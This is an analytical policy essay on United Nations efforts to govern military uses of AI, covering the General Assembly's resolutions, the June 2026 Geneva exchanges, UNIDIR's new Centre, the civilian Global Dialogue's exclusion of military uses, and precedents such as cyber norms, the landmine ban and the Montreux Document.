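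The resolution called for a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026 for states to discuss the Secretary-General's conclusions. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the part of the UN Secretariat that organised the meeting, it was open to the "full participation" of all member states, international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry. This openness carried little risk for governments, because the meeting had no power to make decisions. The Office would write a "factual summary" for the First Committee, recording what people said without making recommendations. Any decision had to wait for the committee's autumn session.

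### The separate vote on nuclear command

AI in nuclear command has its own resolution, which divided governments much more sharply. According to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025), Mexico and other states proposed the resolution, which expresses concern that technical problems with AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, on the same day as resolution 80/58.

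In the resolution, the Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The demand covers systems that include AI, so the resolution doesn't ban AI from them. For example, software could still sort radar signals for an early-warning centre if people remained in control. Despite the word "demand", the resolution is not binding.

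The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They include six of the nine nuclear-armed states, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Their opposition seems at odds with Geiss's view, expressed in Beijing, that countries broadly agree on keeping AI out of nuclear command. Perhaps governments accept the principle but don't want the Assembly to make demands of them in a text that also includes the goal of abolishing their weapons. If so, states' agreement on a principle doesn't reliably show what they will accept in writing.

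The vote also complicates the design of a forum on military AI. Putting nuclear command on the agenda would bring this dispute into the forum, but leaving it off would exclude the use of AI where a mistake could do the most harm. Geiss said in October 2026 that the margin for human judgement was narrowing "including in the nuclear domain", ABC News reported.

### Three days in Geneva

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the informal exchanges of 15–17 June 2026 as the first meeting of their kind under UN auspices. Experts from governments and universities described how armed forces use AI, including software that recommends courses of action to commanders and automatic targeting systems such as the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026.

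Many participants worried about speed. If a program can suggest targets much faster than human analysts, a commander who wants to benefit from that speed has less time to check each one. Participants feared that this would lead to unintended escalation and unnecessary civilian deaths, and that software errors would do more damage. Some also worried about AI in nuclear command, and many insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

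Most of this can happen with software that only suggests targets, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover. This seems the best reason for discussing wider military AI separately, and it holds whether or not the CCW talks succeed.

Proposals for dealing with these risks ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The ban and the pledge differ more in legal force than in ambition. A government that took the pledge seriously might have to give up tools like Maven, which would be a bigger change for many armed forces than a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. But the government could abandon the pledge at the start of a war without breaking any law. An exchange of information would require far less, since an army could describe how it uses AI without changing how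 it uses it.

Delegations did not agree on any of these measures, and Russia opposed all binding ones. They came closer to agreeing on procedure, but accounts differ on how close. Klare reports that participants largely agreed further consultations would be useful. Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury report in *AI in the Military Domain*, on the website Just Security, that most states wanted a new UN process open to all. Many of these states saw the obvious choice as an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join and that usually meets several times under a fixed mandate.

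The two accounts are compatible, because a government that wants a working group will also find more consultations useful. But support for a working group may be weaker than it appears. Several states said its mandate would need careful thought and that the group should focus on specific topics, such as designing responsible systems or confidence-building measures (steps states take to reassure one another about their intentions). A group with that mandate might never discuss the proposed ban on AI in targeting.

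The United States and some other countries stayed away. Russia attended and submitted a working paper. It did not object to a multilateral dialogue as long as the dialogue worked by consensus and included the major powers. China supported a new UN process and used the American absence to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. But Vestner and Cleobury expect China to be cautious about anything that might limit its military advantages.

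States left Geneva without deciding whether to create a new group, what it would discuss, how it would make decisions, or what role companies and campaigners would have. South Korean ambassador Song Si-Jin proposed that governments use the following months to consider what the Assembly should do in the autumn.

### A launch on the last day

UNIDIR launched the Centre on 17 June, the day the exchanges ended. The launch gave Geneva a permanent platform for discussing military AI, while governments had agreed on little more than further talks. Someone who already suspects that voluntary work replaces negotiation could easily see this as an example.

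The timing is poor evidence for that suspicion. UNIDIR had arranged its speakers and invitations before the delegations finished giving their views, so it was not reacting to a failure to agree. The launch also came too late to weaken most of what the delegations said. It doesn't show that states wanted the Centre either, because the paragraphs of resolution 80/58 that set up the exchanges assign the work to the Office for Disarmament Affairs and do not ask for a new institute. UNIDIR probably chose the date mainly because the diplomats were already in Geneva.

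Vestner and Cleobury are among the few outsiders to have assessed the Centre by name. They call it a "stable home" for discussion and institutional knowledge, and expect it to be a useful platform both before and after states create a new process, but they say it "cannot substitute for an intergovernmental process". They don't accuse UNIDIR of trying to make it one, and UNIDIR would presumably agree. Governments could still treat the Centre as enough, and the First Committee's next session was the first chance to see whether they would.

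### What the First Committee decided in October 2026

On 30 October 2026, the First Committee adopted a third resolution from South Korea and the Netherlands, with 171 states in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website (Nguyen, 2026).

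That is a real step, but it is unclear how many states voted against the resolution, when the dialogue would begin, how often it would meet and whether it could adopt recommendations. It is also unclear whether the resolution mentions UNIDIR. The article's keywords include the institute's name, which suggests some connection but doesn't show that states gave it a task.

The full Assembly has probably also adopted the resolution, though this is unconfirmed. The text was unlikely to fail there after receiving 171 votes in committee. The Assembly adopted at least one other First Committee text, a Chinese resolution on access to technology for peaceful purposes, on 4 December, Beijing time (万 and 曹, 2026, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, Xinhua). In 2025 it dealt with more than 60 of the committee's texts in a single meeting.

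Wider military AI does not yet have a standing UN forum, but a "structured dialogue" is in prospect. The phrase suggests something more orderly than informal exchanges, perhaps with a fixed agenda or a series of meetings. Another three-day meeting that ends with a factual summary would repeat the June exchanges, while regular meetings that can make recommendations would be close to the working group many states wanted. The word "responsible" suggests that the dialogue will focus more on good practice than on prohibitions.

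Support for the resolutions didn't fall after the Centre opened. The text won 171 votes in committee, compared with 167 in the full Assembly the year before, although attendance varies between the two bodies and a difference of four means little. It also won more votes than the separate resolution on autonomous weapons, which 163 states supported, according to Stop Killer Robots. Governments may find it easier to support a dialogue than a text that points towards a treaty.

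Timing is a likely reason the sponsors did not get, or did not seek, a full working group. As Vestner and Cleobury had pointed out in the summer, the First Committee would meet before the CCW's parties decided what to do with the expert group. If states created a new group in October, it might overlap with whatever the parties agreed in November, but they risked losing a year if they did nothing. A dialogue looks like a compromise, because it lets states keep discussing the subject and leaves the permanent arrangements for later.

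This excuse no longer holds. In November, the CCW's parties decided which subject the expert group will cover until late 2028, so South Korea and the Netherlands can now design a group to cover the rest of military AI.

### The case for one consolidated forum

Vestner and Cleobury argue that governments have too many places to discuss military AI and that none of them is adequate. The expert group deals only with autonomous weapons. The REAIM summits are outside the UN, and the Assembly has debated the subject without creating a formal process. The United States led a separate political declaration on responsible military use, but has suspended that work despite considerable interest among like-minded states. Vestner and Cleobury argue that such scattered efforts lose focus and momentum, whether they aim for a treaty or voluntary measures.

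They propose an open-ended working group under the General Assembly, preferably in Geneva, that would study specific aspects of how armed forces use AI and make recommendations. They want it to be a "center of gravity" that other forums could organize their work around, but don't expect it to absorb those forums. They accept that states may not create it soon.

This is a sensible response to scattered effort, but the proposal would at first add another forum. The expert group will continue for two years, and another REAIM summit is scheduled. Vestner and Cleobury themselves warn of "process fatigue", because the UN has recently run working groups on biological weapons, cybersecurity and outer space, and governments of all sizes struggle to follow them. A diplomat who covers six subjects alone would benefit from a consolidated forum only if some of the other meetings stopped. An open-ended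 working group would also be temporary unless states kept renewing it.

The group's voting rule would be harder to settle. Vestner and Cleobury suggest that a promise to take decisions by consensus might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, since each could block an outcome it disliked. This might work with Russia, which has asked for consensus. But they also think it "almost certain" that the current US administration would not engage directly with any UN process on military AI. In that case, the promise would give every participating state a veto without bringing in the United States.

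They would also give up a lot for modest protection. Governments insist on consensus in the CCW because a treaty negotiation can create obligations. A working group that produces only recommendations doesn't threaten states' freedom of action in the same way, so there is less reason to let one state block it. But recommendations that Russia and the United States had rejected would be weak evidence of how the most powerful armed forces intend to behave. Majority voting seems better if the forum is meant to develop ideas, though consensus may be unavoidable if the aim is to influence the leading military powers.

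Russia suggested a different venue, the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament and make recommendations by consensus. Earlier in 2026 the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on the Commission's agenda, so the Commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods. Vestner and Cleobury describe the Russian proposal as perhaps mischievous. Russia could present itself as open to dialogue while proposing a forum where the United States was likely to block discussion.

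The REAIM summits are the main alternative outside the UN. The Netherlands began them in The Hague in 2023, and Seoul and A Coruña hosted the next two. Some expected the third to be the last, but Kenya announced during the June exchanges that it would host a fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. The summits bring in companies more easily than UN meetings do, and the United States has not rejected them as firmly as it has rejected a UN role. They are not universal, however, because the organisers have not invited Russia since its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia calls the process "destructive". The same governments lead the summits and the UN resolutions, which shows that a voluntary forum need not reduce its sponsors' interest in a UN process. South Korea, for example, hosted its summit in September 2024 and brought the first resolution to the First Committee two months later.

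### Geiss and the single framework

At the launch, UNIDIR's Director, Geiss, said the Centre's goal was not "a single, unified framework". This can look like disagreement with the proposal for a consolidated forum. If he thinks unity is the wrong goal, one might expect UNIDIR to prefer many forums, with the Centre linking them.

But a forum is a place where governments meet, while a framework is the set of rules or arrangements that they apply. One working group could produce separate recommendations on testing, targeting and nuclear command without creating a unified framework, and several forums could apply the same principles. Geiss was also describing what the Centre hoped to achieve, and the statement does not rule out a new UN forum created by states. Geiss and the two authors could all support a working group that used the Centre's research.

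Vestner and Cleobury differ from Geiss in emphasis. They treat scattered discussion as a problem that governments should solve by giving one forum a central place, while Geiss treats it more as a condition that an institute can manage. If the Centre managed it very well, by telling diplomats in each forum what the other forums were doing and reusing the same research, the scattered system would become easier to work with, and governments would have one less reason to fix it.

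This worry about substitution is more specific than the general complaint about voluntary measures, and nobody appears to have raised it against the Centre by name. It also has a limit, because UNIDIR can pass information between forums but can't change their mandates or settle a conflict between their decisions. The Centre's help might save a small delegation some preparation time, but the delegation would still have to attend all the meetings.

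### Whether the Centre eases the pressure for a forum

The schedule of meetings supports the argument that the Centre fills a gap. The next REAIM summit is ten months after the June exchanges. If the structured dialogue starts after the summit, the First Committee's debate will be the only one governments have had at the UN in between. Officials who want to keep working on targeting software in the meantime need somewhere to do it, and the Centre is a reasonable place. It could also test ideas too sensitive for formal statements, such as how long an officer needs to check a suggested target, before delegations have to take a position on them.

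The argument that the Centre eases pressure for a UN process on military AI depends mostly on appearances. On 20 October, ten days before the First Committee's vote, Geiss spoke at a UN press conference about the Centre's planned Forum. ABC News ran the story under the headline "New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI" and began by attributing the initiative to the United Nations. A minister who read only that much could conclude that the UN now had a process on military AI, when a research institute had announced a discussion group and governments had not yet voted.

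There is no sign that this misunderstanding affected the vote. The First Committee supported a further step by a large majority, and its diplomats know the difference between UNIDIR and the General Assembly. The obstacles to a stronger forum also existed before June 2026. The United States had already turned against the resolutions, Russia already wanted a veto, and the sponsors had to wait for the CCW. These obstacles are enough to explain why states chose a dialogue in October, even if the Centre had no influence.

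However, October was an early test, because the Centre had existed for four months and had little to offer as an alternative. The pressure is more likely to ease later, if the Centre has a busy Forum and a full programme of courses while dates and money for the structured dialogue are hard to find. Some governments might then ask why they should pay for both.

Much will depend on how states connect the Centre to the dialogue. If UNIDIR prepares background papers and delegations decide what to do with them, the Centre will be giving ordinary support to an intergovernmental process. It would be different if states asked UNIDIR to run the dialogue, with the Forum as the main meeting. Companies and campaigners would take part, and the discussions might well be better informed, but no government would be accountable for the results. The next resolution from South Korea and the Netherlands could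 show which arrangement states prefer. If the two countries propose a working group and other governments reply that the Centre already does that work, that would be the first direct evidence of substitution.

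## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its exclusion of military uses

UNIDIR also wants the Centre to connect military AI with civilian AI governance, where regulators and companies have more experience of testing and accountability. There is good reason to do so. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, and expects it to affect every area of human activity, including war. But the General Assembly has excluded military uses from the Global Dialogue, the UN's main process on AI, so the Centre has to make the connection outside that process.

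### What the Assembly created in 2025

The Global Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that states adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly settled the details of both in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

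The Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can assess the evidence on a risk but can't tell governments how to respond. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. Its topics include safe AI systems, human rights, human oversight and the lack of skills and computing power in developing countries.

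Under a July 2025 United Nations draft, governments would have negotiated a declaration on priorities for AI governance. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only hold consultations on "common understandings". Governments were evidently cautious about commitments even on civilian AI.

The first paragraph of the preamble states that the resolution and the activities of both bodies are "limited to the non-military domain" and "do not refer to artificial intelligence for ...". This limit became stricter during negotiations. The second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), said only that the Compact was an agreement about the non-military domain. The third, of 24 June, added what Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* calls an explicit clarification that the resolution itself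 did not apply to military uses. The July draft extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. This was probably the most important change, because it gave delegations a text to cite if the experts themselves chose a military topic.

The resolution gives no reason for the exclusion, but the second revision suggests one: if the Compact covers only non-military matters, the bodies it created should too. Other forums were also already dealing with military AI, and Bruun and colleagues describe a "clear separation" within the UN between military and non-military AI.

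The exclusion probably had political reasons too. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted help building their own capacity, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Arguments about targeting could easily have filled a two-day meeting, and could also have prevented consensus on the resolution.

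Excluding military uses did not secure lasting US support for the Panel and the Dialogue. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called both a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, 2 against (Paraguay and the United States) and 2 abstentions. The US delegate wanted the UN to focus on core missions such as international peace and security, although the United States also objects to UN work on military AI.

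### The first meeting in Geneva

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia as co-chairs. Reports of the attendance differ widely:

- CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from a civil society project on digital policy, gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers;
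- EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service, gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries;
- according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.

Some of these figures may include people who registered but did not attend, or who were in Geneva for the other AI events that week.

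The meeting's main product was the co-chairs' summary. According to CADE, its recurring themes were the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, skills and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. The co-chairs also identified four areas of "emerging convergence", based only on their own reading of what they heard. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two are that AI holds promise for development if countries build real capacity, and that unequal access to computing power, data and skills still determines who benefits.

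Secretary-General António Guterres still raised military AI in his opening speech, warning that powerful chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The same report describes "killer robots" as already the norm on the battlefield, which goes well beyond the evidence on weapons that attack people. Despite Guterres's warning, the first day's sessions, as listed in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, were about the benefits of AI, its social and economic effects, and the divides between countries, not military AI. The themes that CADE lists don't include it either.

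### What the Panel can study

The Panel presented its first annual report to the Dialogue on 6 July. It is unclear how far the report goes into the risks of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The mandate excludes military purposes but not every capability that an army might want, so it leaves more room for these risks than it first appears to.

A hospital can use a model that finds software weaknesses to secure its network, a criminal can use it to break in, and a military unit can use it to prepare an attack. The Panel can assess how good the model is and study the first two uses, but not the third. According to EconoTimes, a Microsoft executive told the Security Council in November that the median time from the discovery of a weakness to a working attack was under 24 hours. That figure matters to all three users, and the Panel could examine it without discussing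 military use.

A defence ministry could therefore learn a good deal from the Panel about what AI systems can do, but it would learn less about how officers use them under pressure or how the systems perform when an enemy tries to deceive them.

The Panel could also read its mandate more cautiously and avoid any system with an obvious military use. Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights and digital policy, raised a similar concern during the negotiations. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), its response to the second revision, it feared that the limit would exclude many dual-use systems with clear implications for human rights. The final wording is stricter than that revision.

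### The Second Committee's vote in November 2026

The civilian process has seen conflict even though it excludes military uses. In November, Russia brought a resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue to the Second Committee, the Assembly's committee for economic and financial matters. According to Kommersant's *Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026), Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which excluded military uses. The draft's stated aim was to review the two bodies' first year and confirm governments' support for them.

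The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, but reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN's press release. Kommersant and RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) both give 42, relying on Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov.

The difference does not affect the outcome, but the higher figure is more likely to be right. It brings the number of states taking part to 183, the same as in a vote on sand and dust storms at the same meeting, while the Russian figure brings it to 178. However, EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade resolution, so it may have copied a number from one vote to the other.

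EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Kommersant published the result when it was still the evening of 24 November in New York, so the committee probably voted on the 24th. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, and it is unclear whether that vote has taken place.

None of the reported objections concerned military AI. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Chumakov replied that Russia had removed the most disputed passages, and that some states opposed giving priority to developing countries' needs. Mexico voted in favour but wanted states to respect the two bodies' existing mandates. Zambia abstained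 because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

This makes governments less likely to extend the Dialogue to military uses. They created it without a vote in 2025, but fifteen months later they could not agree on a resolution to support it. Military use is the most sensitive use of AI, and adding it would give them much more to disagree about.

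Kommersant reports that the draft calls for the protection of human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Because military uses were excluded, Russia could sponsor that wording without having to reconcile it with its position in the First Committee that human rights law applies only in peacetime.

### Human rights on the military side

Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta give the fullest critique of this separation in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*. Joris works for ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, and the other two work for Privacy International. All three attended the informal exchanges of June 2026. They object to what they call military exceptionalism, the view that states should govern military AI as a separate domain, if at all. They do not criticise the Centre or discuss the Global Dialogue.

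They argue first that military systems often build on commercial models and that the same companies sell to both markets. Yet delegations in June spoke mostly about the law of war and mentioned rights such as privacy only briefly.

Their best example is data collection. A government might register the faces and fingerprints of everyone who passes a checkpoint, and its army might later use the records to compile a list of targets. Lawyers who specialise in the law of war will ask whether the people on the list are lawful targets, but they may not ask whether the government had a right to collect the data. Joris and colleagues argue that human rights law governs that collection whether or not anyone later uses the resulting system in a war. Under the present division of work, the Global Dialogue can discuss the collection but not its use in targeting. The delegations in June did discuss targeting,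 but largely ignored how the data is collected.

Joris and colleagues also complain that delegations paid little attention to companies. They want governments to put human rights requirements into their contracts with suppliers. They cite the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard for companies to find, prevent and account for the harm they contribute to.

They would build on existing rules for civilian AI, and they cite UNIDIR's Persi Paoli in support. During the June meeting's only hour on proposals for norms, Persi Paoli suggested starting from the frameworks states had already developed for AI in general.

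Applying these principles to military AI is difficult because most of those frameworks exclude military uses. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not cover national defence, and the Assembly's 2024 resolution on trustworthy AI, which Joris and colleagues also cite, concerned the non-military domain. Governments therefore accepted these principles on the understanding that they did not apply to their armed forces. Governments could still copy the principles into military rules, but that would be a new decision, and some would refuse.

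There is also a reasonable case for separate forums, because the law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters, and rules written for banks and hospitals are of little help in deciding when they may do so. Separate forums can still cover human rights. Joris and colleagues want human rights bodies and digital rights specialists to take part in any further UN process on military AI. The structured dialogue that the First Committee approved in October could include them without changing the Global Dialogue's mandate.

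### Which practices the Centre could carry across

In the launch interview, UNIDIR's Persi Paoli said he expected the Centre to have its greatest effect by connecting communities. But some of the civilian methods it hopes to bring into defence would transfer better than others.

| Practice | What could transfer | What secrecy would block | A possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Ways to measure errors in different conditions and after each update | Publication of results that expose a system's weak points | Shared methods and invented test cases |
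| Incident reporting | A standard form for errors and near misses | A public database of failures | Reports to a national body with access to secrets |
| Outside audit | Checks by people independent of the developer | Open access for academics and campaigners | Auditors with security clearance |
| Human rights checks | Questions about where a supplier's data came from | Details of intelligence sources | Contract terms and parliamentary oversight |

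Testing is the easiest to transfer because its methods are rarely secret, even when the results are. A team that tests medical software may measure errors separately for different scanners and groups of patients, since a good average can hide a serious weakness. An army could do the same for drone footage taken in fog, at dusk or over a crowded town. It could also deliberately give officers some wrong suggestions and count how many they catch.

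But war limits even this in two ways. An enemy will try to fool the system with decoys and camouflage, so tests under normal conditions will overestimate its performance. An army may also never learn whether a person it killed was a fighter, whereas a hospital usually finds out later whether a patient had a tumour. Without that knowledge, the army can't calculate a reliable error rate, even if it is willing to share its records.

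Accountability is much harder to transfer from civilian to military AI. In civilian life, it depends partly on people being able to complain. A person refused a loan knows about it and, in many countries, can challenge the decision. Someone whom a program wrongly marks as a fighter probably doesn't know, and may be killed as a result. Parliamentary committees and auditors with security clearances can replace some of this outside pressure, but they work for the same state that uses the system.

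The Centre could therefore succeed with the technical half of its plan but achieve little with the other half. Armies would have better-tested software, but the people affected by its use would have no more means of redress than before. Working with suppliers might narrow this gap, because a company that checks the sources of its data for civilian customers could do the same for military ones. UNIDIR could encourage this through its voluntary framework for industry.

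### Links between the Centre and the Global Dialogue

The Centre and the Global Dialogue appear to have no formal link. Resolution 79/325 does not mention UNIDIR. In the launch interview, UNIDIR cited the July meeting as one of two large gatherings in Geneva that made the Centre timely, but did not claim a role in it.

The resolution leaves some informal openings. It bars UN system employees from the Panel, which presumably excludes UNIDIR's staff, but the Panel may consult outside experts informally. The resolution also encourages UN bodies, within their mandates, to use the Panel's and the Dialogue's work when they train officials or do research.

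Findings can pass more easily from the Panel to UNIDIR's Centre than from the Centre to the Dialogue, because the military exclusion applies to the Panel and the Dialogue but not to UNIDIR. The Centre can teach a Panel finding about AI agents to defence officials the next week. If those officials then discover that a common commercial model fails badly when someone tries to deceive it, the Dialogue can't easily discuss the military side of that failure. UNIDIR would have to present the result as a general finding about the model, which might be enough for engineers but would leave out the military consequences.

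South Korea may help informally, because its diplomats will be working in both the civilian and military discussions. It leads the Assembly's resolutions on military AI with the Netherlands. Its UN ambassador, Jihoon Cha, will also co-chair the second Dialogue with Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Cha will help choose the Dialogue's main topics, but only within its civilian remit.

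The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. Governments could then remove the military exclusion, or keep it and arrange regular exchanges between the Dialogue and whatever forum they have set up for military AI by then. The second option seems more realistic, and UNIDIR could prepare for it by showing delegations a few cases, such as the checkpoint data, that neither forum can handle alone.

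## Whether voluntary guidance leads to binding rules

Anything the Centre brings from civilian AI into the military field can only be voluntary guidance. Its supporters expect guidance and shared practice to make a later treaty easier to write. Those who worry that the Centre will replace the UN processes expect many governments to go no further than the guidance. Scholars of international law have debated for decades whether voluntary guidance leads to binding rules, and have suggested conditions that make each result more likely.

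### What scholars expect of soft law

Scholars usually call binding rules "hard law" and voluntary measures "soft law". Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), who were then at UNIDIR, list both among the tools that states could apply to military AI.

In an influential 2000 article, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treated the difference between hard and soft law as a matter of degree. According to Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), they judge a rule by how far it obliges states, how precise it is, and how much power it gives a third party to interpret and enforce it. A treaty can therefore be quite soft. A CCW protocol, for example, would bind its members but change very little if it demanded "appropriate" control over autonomous weapons without defining the term and left each army to judge its own compliance.

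Abbott and Snidal expect states to choose hard law when they have a lot to gain from cooperation and a lot to lose if others cheat. Soft law suits states better when they are unsure how a problem will develop, or when a firm commitment would intrude too far on their sovereignty. Soft law is also easier to negotiate and lets them learn as they go. Abbott and Snidal see some soft law as a "way station" towards binding rules, but they think it is often "preferable on its own terms". On this account, voluntary measures should lead to a treaty when uncertainty is the main obstacle and experience reduces it, but governments that are content with voluntary measures have no particular reason to go further.

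Shaffer and Pollack think this account assumes too much harmony. States may all want a common rule and still fight over who has to change, which they call distributive conflict. When there is little such conflict, soft and hard law tend to build on each other. For example, governments first addressed ozone depletion and foreign bribery through soft instruments, then agreed on binding ones once European states were convinced.

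Shaffer and Pollack expect that when powerful states disagree and several forums deal with the same subject, each side will take its case to the forum that suits it and use one text to weaken another. The European Union did this after it failed to win a general exception for culture in world trade rules. It backed a European declaration on cultural diversity in 2000, and a global declaration and then a convention followed at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. In a single forum that works by consensus, states have the same motive but less opportunity, because any of them can block a rival text.

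Shaffer and Pollack's theory is mainly about soft law that states use against existing binding rules, as in the two security disputes they studied (2011), one of which concerned humanitarian intervention. It doesn't fit the Centre exactly, because there is no treaty on autonomous weapons to undermine. The fear that guidance could prevent a future treaty is an extension of their argument. But they also argue that legal texts do not act, so one has to ask who uses them and for what purpose. This applies directly to the Centre, since two governments could use the same UNIDIR guideline in opposite ways.

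### Cyber norms and a permanent forum

Russia brought information security to the General Assembly in 1998. Groups of government experts began meeting in 2004, and three of them reached consensus between 2010 and 2015. The 2013 group agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. The 2015 group added eleven voluntary norms, including one against cyber operations that intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law.

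In December 2015 the Assembly called on states to be guided by that report. That month, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

The next expert group failed to agree in 2017. In 2018 the Assembly set up two bodies on the same subject: a working group open to all states, proposed by Russia, and another expert group, proposed by the United States. Both reached consensus in 2021. A second open working group then met until July 2025, when states agreed to replace it with a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism.

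States have not agreed on a treaty about how they may behave in cyberspace. Russia has proposed one, but the United States and its allies have mostly argued that existing law and the voluntary norms are enough for now, and that states should put these into practice first. The UN convention on cybercrime is binding, but a separate committee negotiated it and it deals mainly with criminals.

This is the closest of the three cases to what campaigners fear, because governments did cite voluntary norms as a reason not to start work on a treaty. But the norms may not have changed the outcome, since the United States had doubted the need for a treaty long before 2015 and would probably have opposed one anyway. Shaffer and Pollack's theory explains the rival bodies of 2018 well, since each power backed the forum it preferred, but it explains less well why the two sides returned to a single forum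 while they still disagreed about a treaty.

UNIDIR staff supported several of the groups and later helped states test their directory of contacts for cyber incidents. This work helped the process function but did not settle the dispute over a treaty. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (September 2026) drew lessons from cyber norms for military AI, including on cooperation, accountability and building confidence. If military AI follows the same course as cyber, the Centre's supporters can expect a lasting forum sooner than a treaty.

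### Landmines and a treaty outside the CCW

The rules that came before the landmine treaty were weak but binding, so the landmine case is a poor test of whether voluntary guidance leads to binding rules. It is more useful for testing whether weak measures reduce the pressure for stronger ones.

The CCW's 1980 protocol on mines restricted their use without banning them. The parties failed to strengthen it in Vienna in 1995, but adopted amendments by consensus in May 1996. The amended version required armies to make anti-personnel mines detectable and to fit many of them with self-destruct mechanisms, but let states delay some of these changes for nine years.

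Some governments had already gone further on their own. The United States had suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, and Belgium had banned the weapons in 1995. In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference of sympathetic states in Ottawa and challenged them to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated it in Oslo that September, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in December. It took effect in March 1999.

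The weak protocol evidently did not satisfy the governments that wanted a ban, and it may have helped them by showing how little consensus could achieve. Another forum was also available to them. Shaffer and Pollack expect states to move between forums when they disagree, and here the supporters of stricter rules moved.

Research also helped. A 1996 ICRC study of how armies had used mines in 26 conflicts concluded that the weapons had limited military value. This was an answer to the generals, and it came from outside the UN. UNIDIR was not a leading participant in the campaign or the negotiations.

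The comparison between landmines and autonomous weapons is weaker than campaigners might like, because mines were a cheap and familiar weapon that many armies could give up, whereas governments expect autonomous drones to become more important. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the mine ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it in late 2025 and early 2026 because of the threat from Russia. A treaty without the main military powers can change a great deal, but its members are most likely to leave when they feel threatened by states outside it.

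### Private military companies and the Montreux Document

Switzerland and the ICRC led the work on the Montreux Document, which 17 states, including the United States, Britain and China, completed in September 2008. It restates the law that already applies to private military and security companies in war and lists about 70 good practices, such as checking a company's past conduct before hiring it. It creates no obligations. In 2010, 58 companies signed a separate code of conduct, and an association to oversee the code followed in 2013.

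In October 2010 the UN Human Rights Council created a working group of states to consider an international framework, possibly a binding one. The United States and Britain voted against it. In 2017 the Council set up a new group to draft the content of a framework but left open whether it would be binding, much as the CCW's parties did for autonomous weapons in 2023. The Council renewed the mandate in 2020 and 2023. States do not appear to have adopted a text yet.

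The talks came after the voluntary document but probably did not result from it, since a group of UN experts on mercenaries had prepared its own draft convention by 2010. Several Western governments preferred to build on the Montreux Document and the code. As with cyber norms, powerful states could agree to restate existing law and recommend good practice, but not to create new obligations.

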